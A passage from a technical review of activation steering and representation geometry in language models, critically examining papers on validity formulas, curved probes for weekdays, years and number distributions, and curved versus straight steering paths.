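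Across three models and four behaviours, these directions accounted for only 1% to 5% of the steering vector's squared length. Steering along that part alone produced the opposite of the intended behaviour on 53% to 100% of inputs, depending on the condition. Removing that part improved open-ended text in all 25 conditions tested, although the removal moved the steered activation by only about 10% to 22% of the step's length. Such a small change should have had little effect if damage depended only on ordinary distance from natural activations. However, the method was compared against a weak baseline, because the standard vectors came from just 20 pairs of examples and pushed the wrong way at most layers for three of the four behaviours.

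### A formula for declining validity

In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to connect distance from the manifold to loss of capability. They assume that activations from inputs the model handles well lie near a low-dimensional set. They define validity as a number between 0 and 1 that measures how reliably the later layers can decode an activation, and assume that it never rises with distance from that set. They also assume that average validity falls as steering gets stronger, and that this is the main reason capability declines.

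These assumptions don't determine a formula, so they chose a flexible one. For positive steering strength m, average validity is

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₊)²/L₊)^(−p₊)

where m₊ is the strength at which the steering line crosses the manifold, L₊ sets how far validity extends from there, and p₊ sets how fast it falls. Negative strengths have their own three parameters. The formulas for the model's behaviour are then

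preference log-odds = (am + c) D(m) + b

capability log-odds = k D(m) + b′

with a, b, b′, c and k also fitted to the data. Preference combines a linear push towards the concept with the loss of validity, while capability depends on validity alone.

To measure preference and capability, they took pairs of answers to the same question, one showing the concept and one showing its opposite. Preference is the log-odds of the first answer against the second. Capability is the log-odds that the model gives either of the two rather than anything else. Capability therefore falls when probability moves from the pair to the rest of the vocabulary, a change that the theorem by Park and colleagues leaves open. But this measure also counts a shift to a third, perfectly good answer as a loss of capability.

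The formulas fit well for difference-of-means vectors in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with R² (the share of variation that a curve accounts for) between 0.95 and 0.99 on three datasets. Most fits were similarly good when the researchers changed the model's weights instead of adding a vector. The curves were less reliable on new data. When the researchers fitted them to training examples and applied them to test examples, R² for preference with difference-of-means vectors ranged from 0.75 to 0.99 in five of six cases. In the sixth, a test of psychopathic tendencies in Gemma, it was −0.14, worse than predicting the average every time. Steering had barely worked in that case, raising accuracy from 50% to 53%. For one method of changing the weights, R² fell as low as −12.03.

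A close fit is weak evidence for the geometry, because the formula can take many shapes. At high strength, am·D(m) scales as m^(1 − 2p₊), so preference keeps rising if p₊ is below ½, levels off if it is ½, and falls if it is above ½. D alone has six parameters over the full range of strengths, and each curve has two or three more.

Xu and colleagues also never measured the distance to the manifold. They inferred it from the decline in capability that it was supposed to explain, so any other effect that worsens with steering strength would explain the decline equally well. In some cases capability peaked slightly away from m = 0, which they take as a sign that unsteered activations may not lie exactly on the manifold. This is hard to reconcile with the assumption that natural activations define the manifold.

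### The same curves without a manifold

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives similar curves without assuming a curved manifold or a region that the network handles badly. In its simplified model, each context has its own freely chosen vector, a linear map turns that vector into next-token scores, and training has matched the probabilities in the data perfectly. Adding a difference-of-means vector with strength α then multiplies each token's probability p(z) by exp(αM(z)), up to a rescaling that makes the probabilities sum to one. M(z) is the average log-probability of token z after positive contexts minus its average after negative ones.

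For a single context, the resulting increase in cross-entropy (the average penalty for assigning low probability to the token that actually comes next) is

log Σ p(z) exp(αM(z)) − α Σ p(z)M(z) ≈ ½ α² Var(M)

when α is small. The loss rises quadratically because the unsteered model was already at its best, so moving its predictions in either direction makes them worse. The intended change in behaviour is itself part of this loss. A model steered to be joyful predicts ordinary, less joyful text less well, even if everything it writes is fluent.

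The validity formula also declines quadratically near zero when m₊ = 0, since D(m) is then about 1 − p₊m²/L₊. The two accounts agree at high strength too. A real transformer normalises activations before the output, so a very large αv determines nearly all of the normalised activation, and the predictions stop depending on the prompt. Performance therefore levels off, much as the validity formula does when D approaches zero. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found both the quadratic rise and the plateau in eleven language models. The probability that the text showed the target concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve, as their theory predicts.

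Their theory may also explain why strongly steered text degenerates. As α grows, most tokens related to the concept become more likely and then less likely, until a few dominate. In real models at α = 200, the most likely next tokens under a "joy" vector included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". A model that keeps choosing from the same few words regardless of context will repeat itself, as many of the oversteered refusals in Bodin and colleagues' experiments probably did.

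## Measuring curvature and reading concepts along curves

To measure how curved a real model's activations are, researchers have mostly used probes, which are small models trained to read a concept from activations. The structure a probe can detect depends on the shape it is designed to fit.

### Lines, planes and curves

A linear probe reads a concept's value from an activation h as

ẑ = w·h + b

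where w is a list of weights and b is an offset, both fitted to labelled examples. The reading depends only on how far h lies along the direction w. On the idealised weekday circle, this loses information. If w points from the centre towards Monday, Tuesday and Sunday both read 0.62, Wednesday and Saturday both read −0.22, and Thursday and Friday both read −0.90. Turning w slightly separates these pairs but still leaves the days out of order.

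Two linear readings are enough for a circle. If p₁ and p₂ are perpendicular directions in its plane, and h is measured from its centre, the position on the circle is the angle

θ̂ = atan2(p₂·h, p₁·h)

where atan2 gives the angle of the point with those two coordinates. For a curve of any other shape, a probe can look for the nearest point:

û = argmin_u ‖h − c(u)‖

Here c(u) is the fitted curve and u is the position along it. Unlike a linear reading, a reading based on the nearest point depends on the choice of metric. It is also unstable near the middle of a loop, where many points on the curve are almost equally close.

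Reading positions along a curve doesn't require fitting one. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) took GPT-2 small's activations for the years 1900 to 1999, linked each to its ten nearest neighbours, and measured distances along the links. Ranking the activations by their distance from 1900 put the years in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99.

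### The weekday circle

Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle using a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild each activation from a few vectors in a large learned dictionary. They grouped dictionary vectors that pointed in similar directions and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In both GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, the activations rebuilt from one group formed a circle with the seven days in calendar order, and those rebuilt from another group did the same for the months.

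The circle is only part of the shape. Engels and colleagues usually saw the circle most clearly in the second and third principal components (the directions of second and third greatest variation). The first component measured intensity and set the circle's radius, so they describe the whole shape as closer to a cone. Modell and colleagues scaled every vector to the same length, plotted Mistral's weekdays and months in three dimensions, and found that both loops also bend out of the plane.

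To read the day, Engels and colleagues fitted a circular probe, which amounts to two linear regressions. They reduced each activation to its top five principal components, Wh, and chose the matrix P that minimises

Σ ‖P W h − (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))‖²

where k numbers the days from 0 to 6. They then used the probe to test whether models rely on the circle to answer questions such as what day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 such questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. GPT-2 managed only 8, about as many as guessing would give, even though it has the circle too. A model can therefore arrange the days in a circle without being able to do arithmetic with them.

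For Mistral and Llama, the researchers moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. In Mistral, they also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the answers suggested that the day depends on the angle.

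This matters for steering because a straight path also changes the angle. On the idealised circle, the line from Monday to Thursday passes through the angles for Tuesday and Wednesday near the centre, where the angle changes quickly. One of those two days is the closest in angle for about 29% of the line, compared with two thirds of the arc. If only the angle matters, linear steering still passes through the right days in the right order, but Tuesday and Wednesday take up less of the path.

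It is less clear whether positions between the days mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lay closer to Sunday than "very late on Monday", which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta and colleagues found the same effect in Llama 3.1 8B, but it was small. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, about as far as phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of when a train leaves by less than 0.02 hours. A step of the same length out of the circle's plane, along the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

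Uncertainty about the day doesn't place activations on the arcs between days either. Gupta and colleagues used sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and varied how strongly the sentences favoured each day. As the two days became equally likely, the activation moved towards the centre by 21% to 27% of its radius but stayed at roughly the angle of one of the days. A probe that reports only the nearest point on the ring would not detect this movement towards the centre.

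Such probes can also misread weekdays in ordinary text. In web excerpts ending in a weekday, activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius, while neighbouring days were 0.90 apart. The seven clusters became distinct only after Gupta and colleagues swapped the other six days into each excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven versions, which reduced the scatter to 0.23. The preceding text thus shifts the whole ring without turning it much, so an angle measured from a fixed centre in this plane can give the wrong day even when the days keep their positions relative to one another.

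### What a good linear probe leaves open

A linear probe can read a concept perfectly from a curved manifold. Suppose a model represents a number z between 0 and 1 as the point (z, z²), which lies on a parabola. The first coordinate equals z, so a linear probe can recover z without error, however strongly the curve bends in the second coordinate.

Modell and colleagues argue that such bending may be useful to the model. Each layer starts with linear operations, and a linear operation on a straight representation can only produce a multiple of z plus a constant. On the parabola, it can also produce z − z², which is highest when z is ½ and could be used to detect intermediate values. If the curve bends through more dimensions, linear operations can produce more functions of z. Curvature is therefore compatible with the idea that models store information in a form that linear operations can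 extract.

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, turned this idea into a probe. An ordinary linear probe predicts a fixed target, such as the year a song came out. Modell's probe also chooses the target, by searching for functions f of the year that are easy to predict from activations:

minimise Σᵢ (f(zᵢ) − w·hᵢ − b)² + λ₁‖w‖² + λ₂ ∫ f″(z)² dz

The last two terms penalise large weights and wiggly functions. Each f must have a mean of zero and a variance of one, and must be uncorrelated with the functions already found. For each function fₖ, a further regression finds the direction uₖ in which activations move as fₖ changes. The fitted curve is then

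c(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + … + u_d f_d(z)

The method distinguishes the weights w used for reading from the directions u used for steering, as do Yao and colleagues. It can also test whether a representation lies along a straight line, since such a representation should yield only one predictable function.

Modell applied the probe to Llama 2 7B's activations for 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020 and found several such functions. The activations predicted some of these functions more accurately than they predicted the year itself, and combinations of the functions picked out single decades. Steering along the fitted curve also influenced the release years the model gave.

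The derivation assumes that everything else in the activation is independent of the year, which is doubtful for popular culture. For example, if the model had a separate direction for disco, the probe could falsely show a bend in the time curve around the late 1970s.

In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of confusion in three models doing two-digit addition and multiplication. For each quantity they studied, such as a digit or a carry, they asked whether the activations encode it, what shape it forms, whether the shape belongs to that quantity or to a related one, and whether the model's output depends on the shape.

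Their results on shape are good evidence of curvature. In all 338 comparisons that strongly supported one exact shape, that shape was either a ribbon (a helix whose radius changes with the value) or a torus, even though a straight line was among the candidates. They then removed the directions of related quantities from the activations and fitted the shapes again. By their test, only 19% of 1,330 shapes belonged to the quantity being studied, and only 46 cases passed on all four questions.

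The test of ownership is strict, however, because a shape passes only if the evidence for it increases when the related quantities are removed. If the evidence stays the same, the shape fails. The shapes that failed also affected the model's output about as often as those that passed. Kumar and colleagues measured this by intervening on the directions each shape occupies, of which there are at most five. This produced about 61% of the effect of intervening on all the directions the probe had found, typically nine. That is close to their share of the directions, so the directions in the shape may matter little more than the others.

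Curvature can also limit how well a linear probe separates two groups. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) considers two clusters separated by a distance r along a curved manifold. A linear probe can use only the straight distance between them. On a sphere of radius R this is 2R sin(r/2R), which never exceeds 2R, so the probe's accuracy levels off as the clusters move apart along the surface. Whether a probe that follows the curve does better depends on the noise. In simulations with equal noise in every direction, even a method that knew the true sphere and used distances along it recovered almost none of the lost accuracy.

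### Beliefs about a normal distribution

Weekdays take only seven values, so they are a poor test of whether a model can represent a continuous quantity along a curve. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) used a task with a continuous answer. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, without stating its mean or standard deviation. The model has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so its next-token probabilities form a distribution over numbers. After about 100 numbers, this distribution closely matched the true one.

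The activations traced a smooth curve as the mean varied from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, with the standard deviation fixed at 100. Varying the standard deviation with the mean fixed at 500 gave another curve. Activations in models from two other families, OLMo and LFM, formed similar shapes.

Sarfati and colleagues predicted the activations for a new mean and standard deviation by adding the displacements along the mean and standard deviation curves, but the predictions missed the true centroids. The effect of changing the mean therefore depends on the standard deviation, so a steering vector for one may not work when the other has a different value.

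The researchers trained a linear field probe to read the mean. This is a family of linear probes with one weight vector for each of the nine means, and the predicted mean is the one whose weight vector has the largest product with the activation. The probe was right 87% of the time at the first layer and 99% at the last. Its weight vectors changed gradually from one mean to the next, and interpolating between the vectors for 300 and 400 approximated the vector for 350.

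They also tested whether a probe trained to separate two neighbouring means, 300 and 350, could separate other neighbouring pairs. Its accuracy fell for pairs further from the training pair, which they take as a sign of curvature. But a straight representation could give the same result if the probe's threshold stayed fixed. A threshold near 325 would put both 450 and 500 on the same side, so the probe would do no better than chance on that pair. The test can therefore distinguish a curved representation from a straight one only if the threshold is adjusted for each pair.

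In the steering experiment, Sarfati and colleagues started with activations for a mean of 300 and tried to steer them to a mean of 500. For linear steering, they added half the vector from the centroid for 300 to the centroid for 700. The predicted mean reached 500, but the distribution became much wider than it should have been. When they instead moved the activations along a smooth curve fitted through the centroids, the mean shifted to 500 and the standard deviation stayed close to 100.

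They repeated the comparison with the probe's weight vectors. Adding the difference between the vectors for 700 and 300 again moved the predictions away from the intended family of distributions. Following a smooth path through the weight vectors kept the standard deviation steady, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

This is a clear case in which linear steering changes something it should have left alone. Whether curvature is the cause is less clear, because the researchers steered activations at the last layer. Token scores there are linear in the activation, as in the theorem by Park and colleagues, apart from a final normalisation. Halfway between two activations, the log-probability of each number n is therefore the average of its two original log-probabilities, up to a constant. For exact normal distributions with means of 300 and 700, leaving out constants, that average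 is

−[(n − 300)² + (n − 700)²] / (4 · 100²) = −(n − 500)² / (2 · 100²) − 2

This is a normal distribution with mean 500 and standard deviation 100, as intended. The straight path would have worked in a model with perfectly normal predictions.

The widening must therefore come from some departure from this ideal, and the tails are a likely source. The number 700 is four standard deviations from 300, and if the model assigns too much probability to numbers that far away, the halfway distribution comes out too wide. The final normalisation probably has the opposite effect, because the average of two activations of similar length is shorter than either, and scaling it back up makes the prediction sharper.

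The curve also had more information than the linear method, because it was fitted through centroids for intermediate means, including 500, whereas the linear method used only the two ends. A straight vector from the centroid for 300 to the centroid for 500 would have ended in the same place as the curve. A fairer test would leave out the centroid for 500 when fitting the curve, or give it to linear steering too.

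The model also produces wide distributions without steering when its evidence is mixed. In another experiment, Sarfati and colleagues switched the mean of the list from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The predicted mean moved quickly to 700, but the predicted distribution widened and took about 300 more numbers to return to its proper width. Comparing the linearly steered activations with those recorded just after the switch would show whether steering had created a new kind of state or one that the model normally passes through. Only a new kind of state would support the off-manifold explanation, although steering missed its target either way.

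### Comparing curved and straight distances

Traits such as power-seeking have no natural order of values through which to fit a curve. *Curveball Steering*, which also proposes a curved steering method, instead tries to measure curvature by comparing two distances between the same pair of activations, one along the manifold and one in a straight line. The reasoning is that their ratio should be close to 1 if the space is flat.

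The manifold comes from variational autoencoders. Each of these networks has an encoder, which compresses an activation into a short list of numbers called a latent code z, and a decoder f, which turns the code back into an activation. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and also pushes the codes towards a standard normal distribution. The researchers trained several autoencoders from different random starting points and used them to define a pullback metric on the codes:

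G(z) = (1/M) Σₘ Jₘ(z)ᵀ Jₘ(z) + εI

Here M is the number of autoencoders and Jₘ(z) is the matrix of derivatives of decoder m, which describes how far the decoded activation moves when the code changes slightly. The small term εI keeps the calculation stable. Another version of the metric adds a term for changes in the decoder's uncertainty, to lengthen paths through poorly known regions.

For a pair of codes, the researchers searched for the geodesic under this metric and divided its length by the straight distance between the codes:

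ratio = d_geo(z₁, z₂) / ‖z₁ − z₂‖

They did this for 500 random pairs for each of four concepts: self-awareness, wealth-seeking, power-seeking and corrigibility. Many ratios were well above 1, and their distribution differed between concepts. The paper concludes that activation spaces are not flat and rejects the linearity hypothesis for them.

This conclusion doesn't follow, because the two distances are in different units. The pullback metric measures the path by how far the decoded activation moves, so the top of the fraction is in units of activation space. The bottom is a distance between latent codes. Suppose the activations lie on a perfectly flat plane and every decoder is the same linear map, f(z) = Az. The shortest path is then a straight line, and (ignoring ε) the ratio is

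‖A(z₁ − z₂)‖ / ‖z₁ − z₂‖

If A stretches every direction by a factor of 5, the ratio is 5 for every pair, although nothing is curved. If A stretches one direction by 2 and another by 6, the ratios range from 2 to 6 depending on the pair's direction. A flat space can therefore produce ratios that are high and vary widely.

This probably matters in practice, because training pushes the codes towards a standard scale regardless of the activations' scale, and the decoder has to rescale them. Doubling every activation would roughly double the ratio without changing the manifold's shape. The ratio could also differ between concepts because activations vary more in one dataset than in another.

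Averaging over autoencoders adds another difficulty because independently trained networks can arrange their codes differently. The same code may represent quite different activations in different networks, and the average then combines measurements from different places on the manifold. The uncertainty term can also raise the ratio where data are sparse, even if the manifold is flat there.

In the paper's simulations, the ratio rises as an artificial manifold becomes more curved, but this doesn't establish what ratio a flat set of activations would give. One way to find out would be to generate artificial activations from a flat normal distribution with the same variances and correlations as the real ones, train the autoencoders on them, and compute the ratio again. Only the excess over this baseline could count as evidence of curvature.

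A simpler correction is to measure both distances in activation space. With a single decoder and no extra terms in the metric, this gives

ratio = d_geo(z₁, z₂) / ‖f(z₁) − f(z₂)‖

Apart from numerical error, this ratio can't fall below 1, and it equals 1 for every pair when the decoded activations form a flat sheet. Stretching all activations by the same factor leaves it unchanged. For Monday and Thursday on the idealised circle, the ratio is about 1.38, and the maximum for any two points on a circle is π/2, or about 1.57. The neighbour links that Modell and colleagues used for calendar years would allow a similar comparison without an autoencoder, since path lengths along the links and straight-line distances are both in the units of the activations. This comparison would still need a baseline for noise, because a path that hops between scattered points is longer than a straight line even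 when the points come from a flat surface.

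## Steering along fitted curves in tasks with known structure

Even if activations lie along a curve, steering along it may work no better than steering in a straight line. Wurgaft and colleagues compared the two by moving a model's activations between the same two points along both routes and recording how the outputs changed on the way. Their tasks have answers with an obvious order, such as the days of the week, which makes it easy to see whether the outputs change in order.

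### Fitting the two curves

The main experiments use four addition tasks for Llama 3.1 8B. The first asks which day of the week comes a given number of days after another, and has 49 prompts, one for each combination of day and number. The others use months (84 prompts), letters (48) and people's ages (909). Wurgaft and colleagues recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt at layer 28. They chose a late layer so that the model would already have computed the answer.

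They first reduced each activation to its top 64 principal components. They then averaged the activations of all prompts with the same answer to get a centroid for that answer, so "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both count towards the centroid for Wednesday. Finally, they fitted a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, through every centroid. The curve is a closed loop for weekdays and months and is open for letters and ages.

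Each point on the curve has a coordinate u. For letters and ages, u is the answer's place in the sequence. For weekdays and months, u is the angle in the plane of the top two principal components. The order of the weekdays and months therefore comes from the activations, although the averaging still needs labels.

The second curve describes the outputs. For each prompt, the researchers recorded the probability of every possible answer, plus one number for all other tokens, and averaged these distributions by answer. They then took the square root of each probability. Because probabilities sum to one, the square roots form a vector of length one, and every distribution becomes a point on a sphere. The distance between two distributions p and q is the Hellinger distance:

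d_H(p, q) = (1/√2) ‖√p − √q‖

The distance between two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. The behaviour manifold is a spline fitted through the averaged outputs and constrained to stay on the sphere. For weekdays it is also a loop, because Llama assigns most of the probability to one day and much of the rest to that day's neighbours.

Wurgaft and colleagues then asked whether answers that are far apart on one curve are also far apart on the other. Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months and 0.999 for both letters and ages. With straight-line distances between activations, the correlations fell to 0.89 for weekdays, 0.53 for months, 0.71 for letters and 0.36 for ages. They conclude that the two curves are approximately isometric, meaning distances along one are proportional to distances along the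 other.

The high correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because distances along a curve are sums of steps. The distance from age 20 to age 60, for example, is the sum of 40 steps. Two curves that pass through the ages in the same order will therefore have highly correlated distances unless the steps are very uneven. Even if the 90 steps on each curve had random lengths, unrelated to those on the other curve, with a standard deviation of half the mean, the correlation would still be about 0.98.

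The comparison with straight distances is also unfair, because it correlates straight distances between activations with curved distances between outputs. Straight distances between outputs level off too. Once two distributions barely overlap, their Hellinger distance is close to 1, whether the ages are 20 and 60 or 20 and 90. Correlating straight distances in both spaces would have been a fairer baseline.

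### Straight and curved paths

To steer from one centroid h₀ to another h₁, Wurgaft and colleagues used two paths:

straight: π(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + t h₁

curved: π(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + t u₁)

Here s(u) is the point on the fitted curve with coordinate u, and t runs from 0 to 1. One path interpolates evenly between activations, and the other between coordinates. The researchers replaced the last token's activation with each of 50 points along each path and ran the rest of the model each time. They used 16 prompts for each pair of answers and up to 50 pairs per task, and averaged the outputs over the prompts.

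On the curved path, probability moved through the answers in order, for example from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. On the straight path, it tended to jump between non-adjacent answers, which the paper calls teleportation. Near the middle of that path, tokens that were not answers sometimes received more probability than any single answer.

To put a number on this, Wurgaft and colleagues defined naturalness energy, which measures how far the outputs stray from the behaviour manifold. It uses the Bhattacharyya distance between distributions:

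d_BC(p, q) = −log Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ)

The sum inside the logarithm is the overlap between p and q, which is 1 when they are identical. If γ(t) is the output at point t and M is the behaviour manifold, the energy is

E = ∫₀¹ min_{q∈M} d_BC(γ(t), q) dt

In practice, the energy E is the sum of the distances at the 50 points, so E/50 is the average distance and exp(−E/50) is the typical overlap with the nearest natural output.

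| Task | Energy, curved path | Energy, straight path | Typical overlap, curved | Typical overlap, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.993 | 0.982 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.993 | 0.978 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.953 | 0.870 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.901 | 0.764 |

The straight path has about 2.8 times as much energy on average. The difference is statistically clear in every task, but its practical size varies a lot. For weekdays, the typical overlap differs by only about one percentage point, though overlap is lower on the worst part of the path. If all the straight path's energy came from 10 of the 50 points, the overlap at those points would be about 0.91. For ages, the straight path is far from natural outputs even on average.

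Energy doesn't measure whether the output moves through the days in order. It would be almost zero for an output that jumped straight from a natural "Monday" to a natural "Thursday", and also for one that never left Monday. The orderly transitions appear only in the plots of individual paths.

The energy also depends on a narrow definition of natural behaviour, because the behaviour manifold comes only from questions with one correct answer. A sentence that leaves Monday and Thursday equally likely could lead a model to split its probability between them without any intervention, yet this output would count as unnatural. Gupta and colleagues found that such sentences also move activations towards the centre of the weekday circle, roughly where the straight path goes.

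### Why probability jumps between days

Part of the explanation is the softmax, the final step that turns token scores into probabilities. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, studied straight paths between two vectors that feed directly into this step. As in the last-layer experiment by Sarfati and colleagues, such a path averages log-probabilities, so the probability of token y at point t is

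p_t(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1−t) p₁(y)^t

where p₀ and p₁ are the distributions at the two ends. Halfway along, a token does well only if it is reasonably likely at both ends. Between a context that called for "Paris" and one that called for "Berlin", both names lost probability, while words that suited either context, such as "the", gained it.

As an invented example with weekdays, suppose the model assigns 90% probability to Monday at one end and 90% to Thursday at the other, with a little on neighbouring days and 2.6% on tokens that aren't days. If those other tokens keep the same relative probabilities at both ends, the formula gives the following.

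| Token | Start | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 90% | 27% | 0.2% |
| Tuesday | 3% | 8% | 0.5% |
| Wednesday | 0.5% | 8% | 3% |
| Thursday | 0.2% | 27% | 90% |
| The other three days | 3.7% | 13% | 3.7% |
| Tokens that aren't days | 2.6% | 17% | 2.6% |

The answer jumps from Monday to Thursday because neither Tuesday nor Wednesday is the most likely day at any point on the path. The probability of tokens that aren't days rises more than sixfold because these tokens are equally likely at both ends. If Thursday's probability at the start and Monday's at the end were 0.05% instead of 0.2%, these tokens together would be more likely at the midpoint than any single day.

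The example reproduces both failures that Wurgaft and colleagues observed, even though no later layer mishandles an unfamiliar activation. It isn't an exact model of their experiment, because Oozeer and colleagues count about three layers between layer 28 and the output. But averaging the scores of two confident predictions is enough to produce jumps, so jumps are weak evidence of damage inside the network.

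The jumps also suggest that the weekday activations at layer 28 have structure beyond a flat circle. If the scores depended linearly on position in the circle's plane alone, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday would slightly favour Tuesday and Wednesday. Each day probably also has its own components outside the plane, which fade along the straight path but which the fitted curve passes through in turn.

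### Working back from the outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, starting from outputs and searching for activations that would produce them. Their targets were 20 evenly spaced distributions on the behaviour manifold between two answers. They started with a straight line in the space of the first 32 principal components and bent it into a smooth path by adjusting 10 control points to minimise the squared Hellinger distance between the model's outputs and the targets. The search did not use the activation curve.

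They then measured how closely the resulting path followed the curved steering path:

R² = 1 − Σₜ ‖xₜ − c(xₜ)‖² / Σₜ ‖xₜ − x̄‖²

where xₜ is a point on the optimised path, c(xₜ) is the nearest point on the curved path and x̄ is the mean of the xₜ. An R² of 1 means that every optimised point lies on the curved path. The values were 0.77 for weekdays, 0.75 for months, 0.78 for letters and 0.47 for ages. Straight paths scored 0.42, 0.32, 0.23 and 0.24.

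This is stronger evidence than the distance correlations. A weekday output has only seven free numbers, while each point on the path has 32 coordinates, so many different activations could have produced the same outputs. The search also began on the straight line, so stopping it too early would have biased the result towards the straight path.

For months, letters and ages, the researchers added a small penalty to keep the activation vector's length close to a steady progression between its values at the two ends of the path. This may have pushed the path outwards towards the curve, since a straight line across a loop passes closer to its centre. Weekdays had no such penalty and their R² was about as high, so the penalty can't explain the whole result.

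Some agreement between the optimised path and the curve was inevitable, because a path that produces a natural "Tuesday" output has to reach an activation that makes the model answer "Tuesday", and the Tuesday centroid is one such activation. The R² also excludes movement in directions that the curved path barely uses, so it could miss differences between the two paths. In the age task, where the outputs constrain the activations most tightly, the curve explains less than half of the variation along the optimised path.

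### Flat, density and pullback metrics

Wurgaft and colleagues present straight steering, curved steering and the reverse search as shortest paths under three different metrics. Under a metric G(h), a small step δ from the activation h has length √(δᵀG(h)δ).

Straight steering corresponds to the flat metric, G = I.

The density metric makes steps longer where natural activations are rare:

G(h) = (α e^(−E(h)) + β)⁻¹ I

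This E(h) is a different kind of energy, low where natural activations are common and high where they are rare, so e^(−E(h)) acts as a density estimate. The metric comes from *Follow the Energy, Find the Path* (Bethune, Vigouroux and colleagues, 2025), which used it to find paths between images. The paper sets the constants α and β so that G is about I on the data and 1,000 times I in empty regions. If the density is scaled to 1 on the data, then β = 0.001 and α = 0.999. Length depends on the square root of G, so a step through an empty region is about 32 times as long under this metric as the same step on the data.

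On the idealised weekday circle, the arc from Monday to Thursday is only 1.38 times as long as the straight line. With these constants, the arc is a much shorter route than the line if natural activations are common all along it. But Gupta and colleagues found no activations on the arcs between the seven clusters. If each cluster were a single point, the shortest path would again be the straight line.

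A path from cluster to cluster becomes worthwhile only if the clusters are wide enough. The straight hops from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday have a total length of 2.60, compared with 1.95 for the direct line. If travel inside a cluster costs almost nothing, a cluster of radius r saves 2r on each of the three hops, but only 2r in total on the direct line. The hops are then cheaper if

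2.60 − 6r < 1.95 − 2r

which means that r must be more than about 0.16 of the circle's radius. Wurgaft and colleagues steered along the spline instead of computing shortest paths from an estimated density, which amounts to assuming that the density is high everywhere on the spline. Interpolating the coordinate doesn't always give the shortest route along the curve either. In Goodfire's demonstration, the path from Monday to Friday goes through Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, although going back through Sunday and Saturday would be shorter.

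The pullback metric measures a step by how much it changes the output. Let F(h) be the vector of square-rooted output probabilities that the model produces from activation h, and let J be the matrix of its derivatives. A small step δ changes the output by about Jδ, and the squared length of this change is

(Jδ)ᵀ(Jδ) = δᵀ(JᵀJ)δ

so the metric is

G(h) = J(h)ᵀJ(h) + εI

Without the small term εI, any step that left the output unchanged would have zero length. Most directions in activation space leave the output unchanged, since the activation has 4,096 dimensions and the weekday output has only seven. Apart from the contribution of ε, a path's length under this metric is the length of the path its outputs trace.

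Orderly transitions come from the fitted output curve, and the pullback metric only carries that order back to the activations. On the sphere of square-rooted probabilities, the shortest route from a pure "Monday" to a pure "Thursday" blends the two gradually, with half the probability on each at the midpoint. Going through a pure "Tuesday" and a pure "Wednesday" is three times as long. To get this orderly route, Wurgaft and colleagues have to measure distance along the behaviour manifold, which they fitted through the averaged output for each answer.

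### Grids, cylinders and uncertain answers

Llama learned the structure of weekdays and ages in training. To test a structure that it could only learn from the prompt, Wurgaft and colleagues assigned unrelated words, such as "film" and "rain", to the points of a 5 × 5 grid. They gave the model a sequence of 2,048 words produced by moving at random between neighbouring points. With enough of this sequence in its context, the model learns to predict that the next word will be a neighbour of the current one.

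The researchers fitted a smooth sheet through the centroids of the 25 words, using each word's true row and column as coordinates. Distances along this sheet correlated at 0.99 with distances along a similar sheet of outputs, compared with 0.90 for straight-line distances between activations. On a 9 × 9 cylinder, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.81. Steering along the sheet could move the model's apparent position vertically or horizontally on the grid with little movement in the other direction. Steering in a straight line made the position jump between the two ends.

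This experiment makes it less likely that curved steering works only for sequences that are common in text. It also shows that following a surface can change one quantity while barely changing another, which steering must do to avoid side effects. But the experimenters gave the method the true layout of the grid, and nobody has a comparable layout for most behaviours. The evidence for independent control is mainly plots of example paths.

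Wurgaft and colleagues also made the weekday questions harder by asking Llama 3.1 70B to add up to 20 days. They grouped the prompts by the size of the number added. Each group's activations formed a circle, and together the circles made a curved, cylinder-like surface. Steering around the circles for numbers up to 15 kept the days in order, but the answers were less certain on the circles for larger numbers. The model's natural activations therefore include states of greater uncertainty, which a single curve through the averages leaves out.

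### A car on a curved path

The last test uses Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a car has to build momentum to escape a valley. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small network to predict the next video frame from the current frame and an action. The network's image encoder turns each frame into a vector of 64 numbers. The researchers averaged these vectors over frames with the car in nearly the same position and fitted a curve through the averages.

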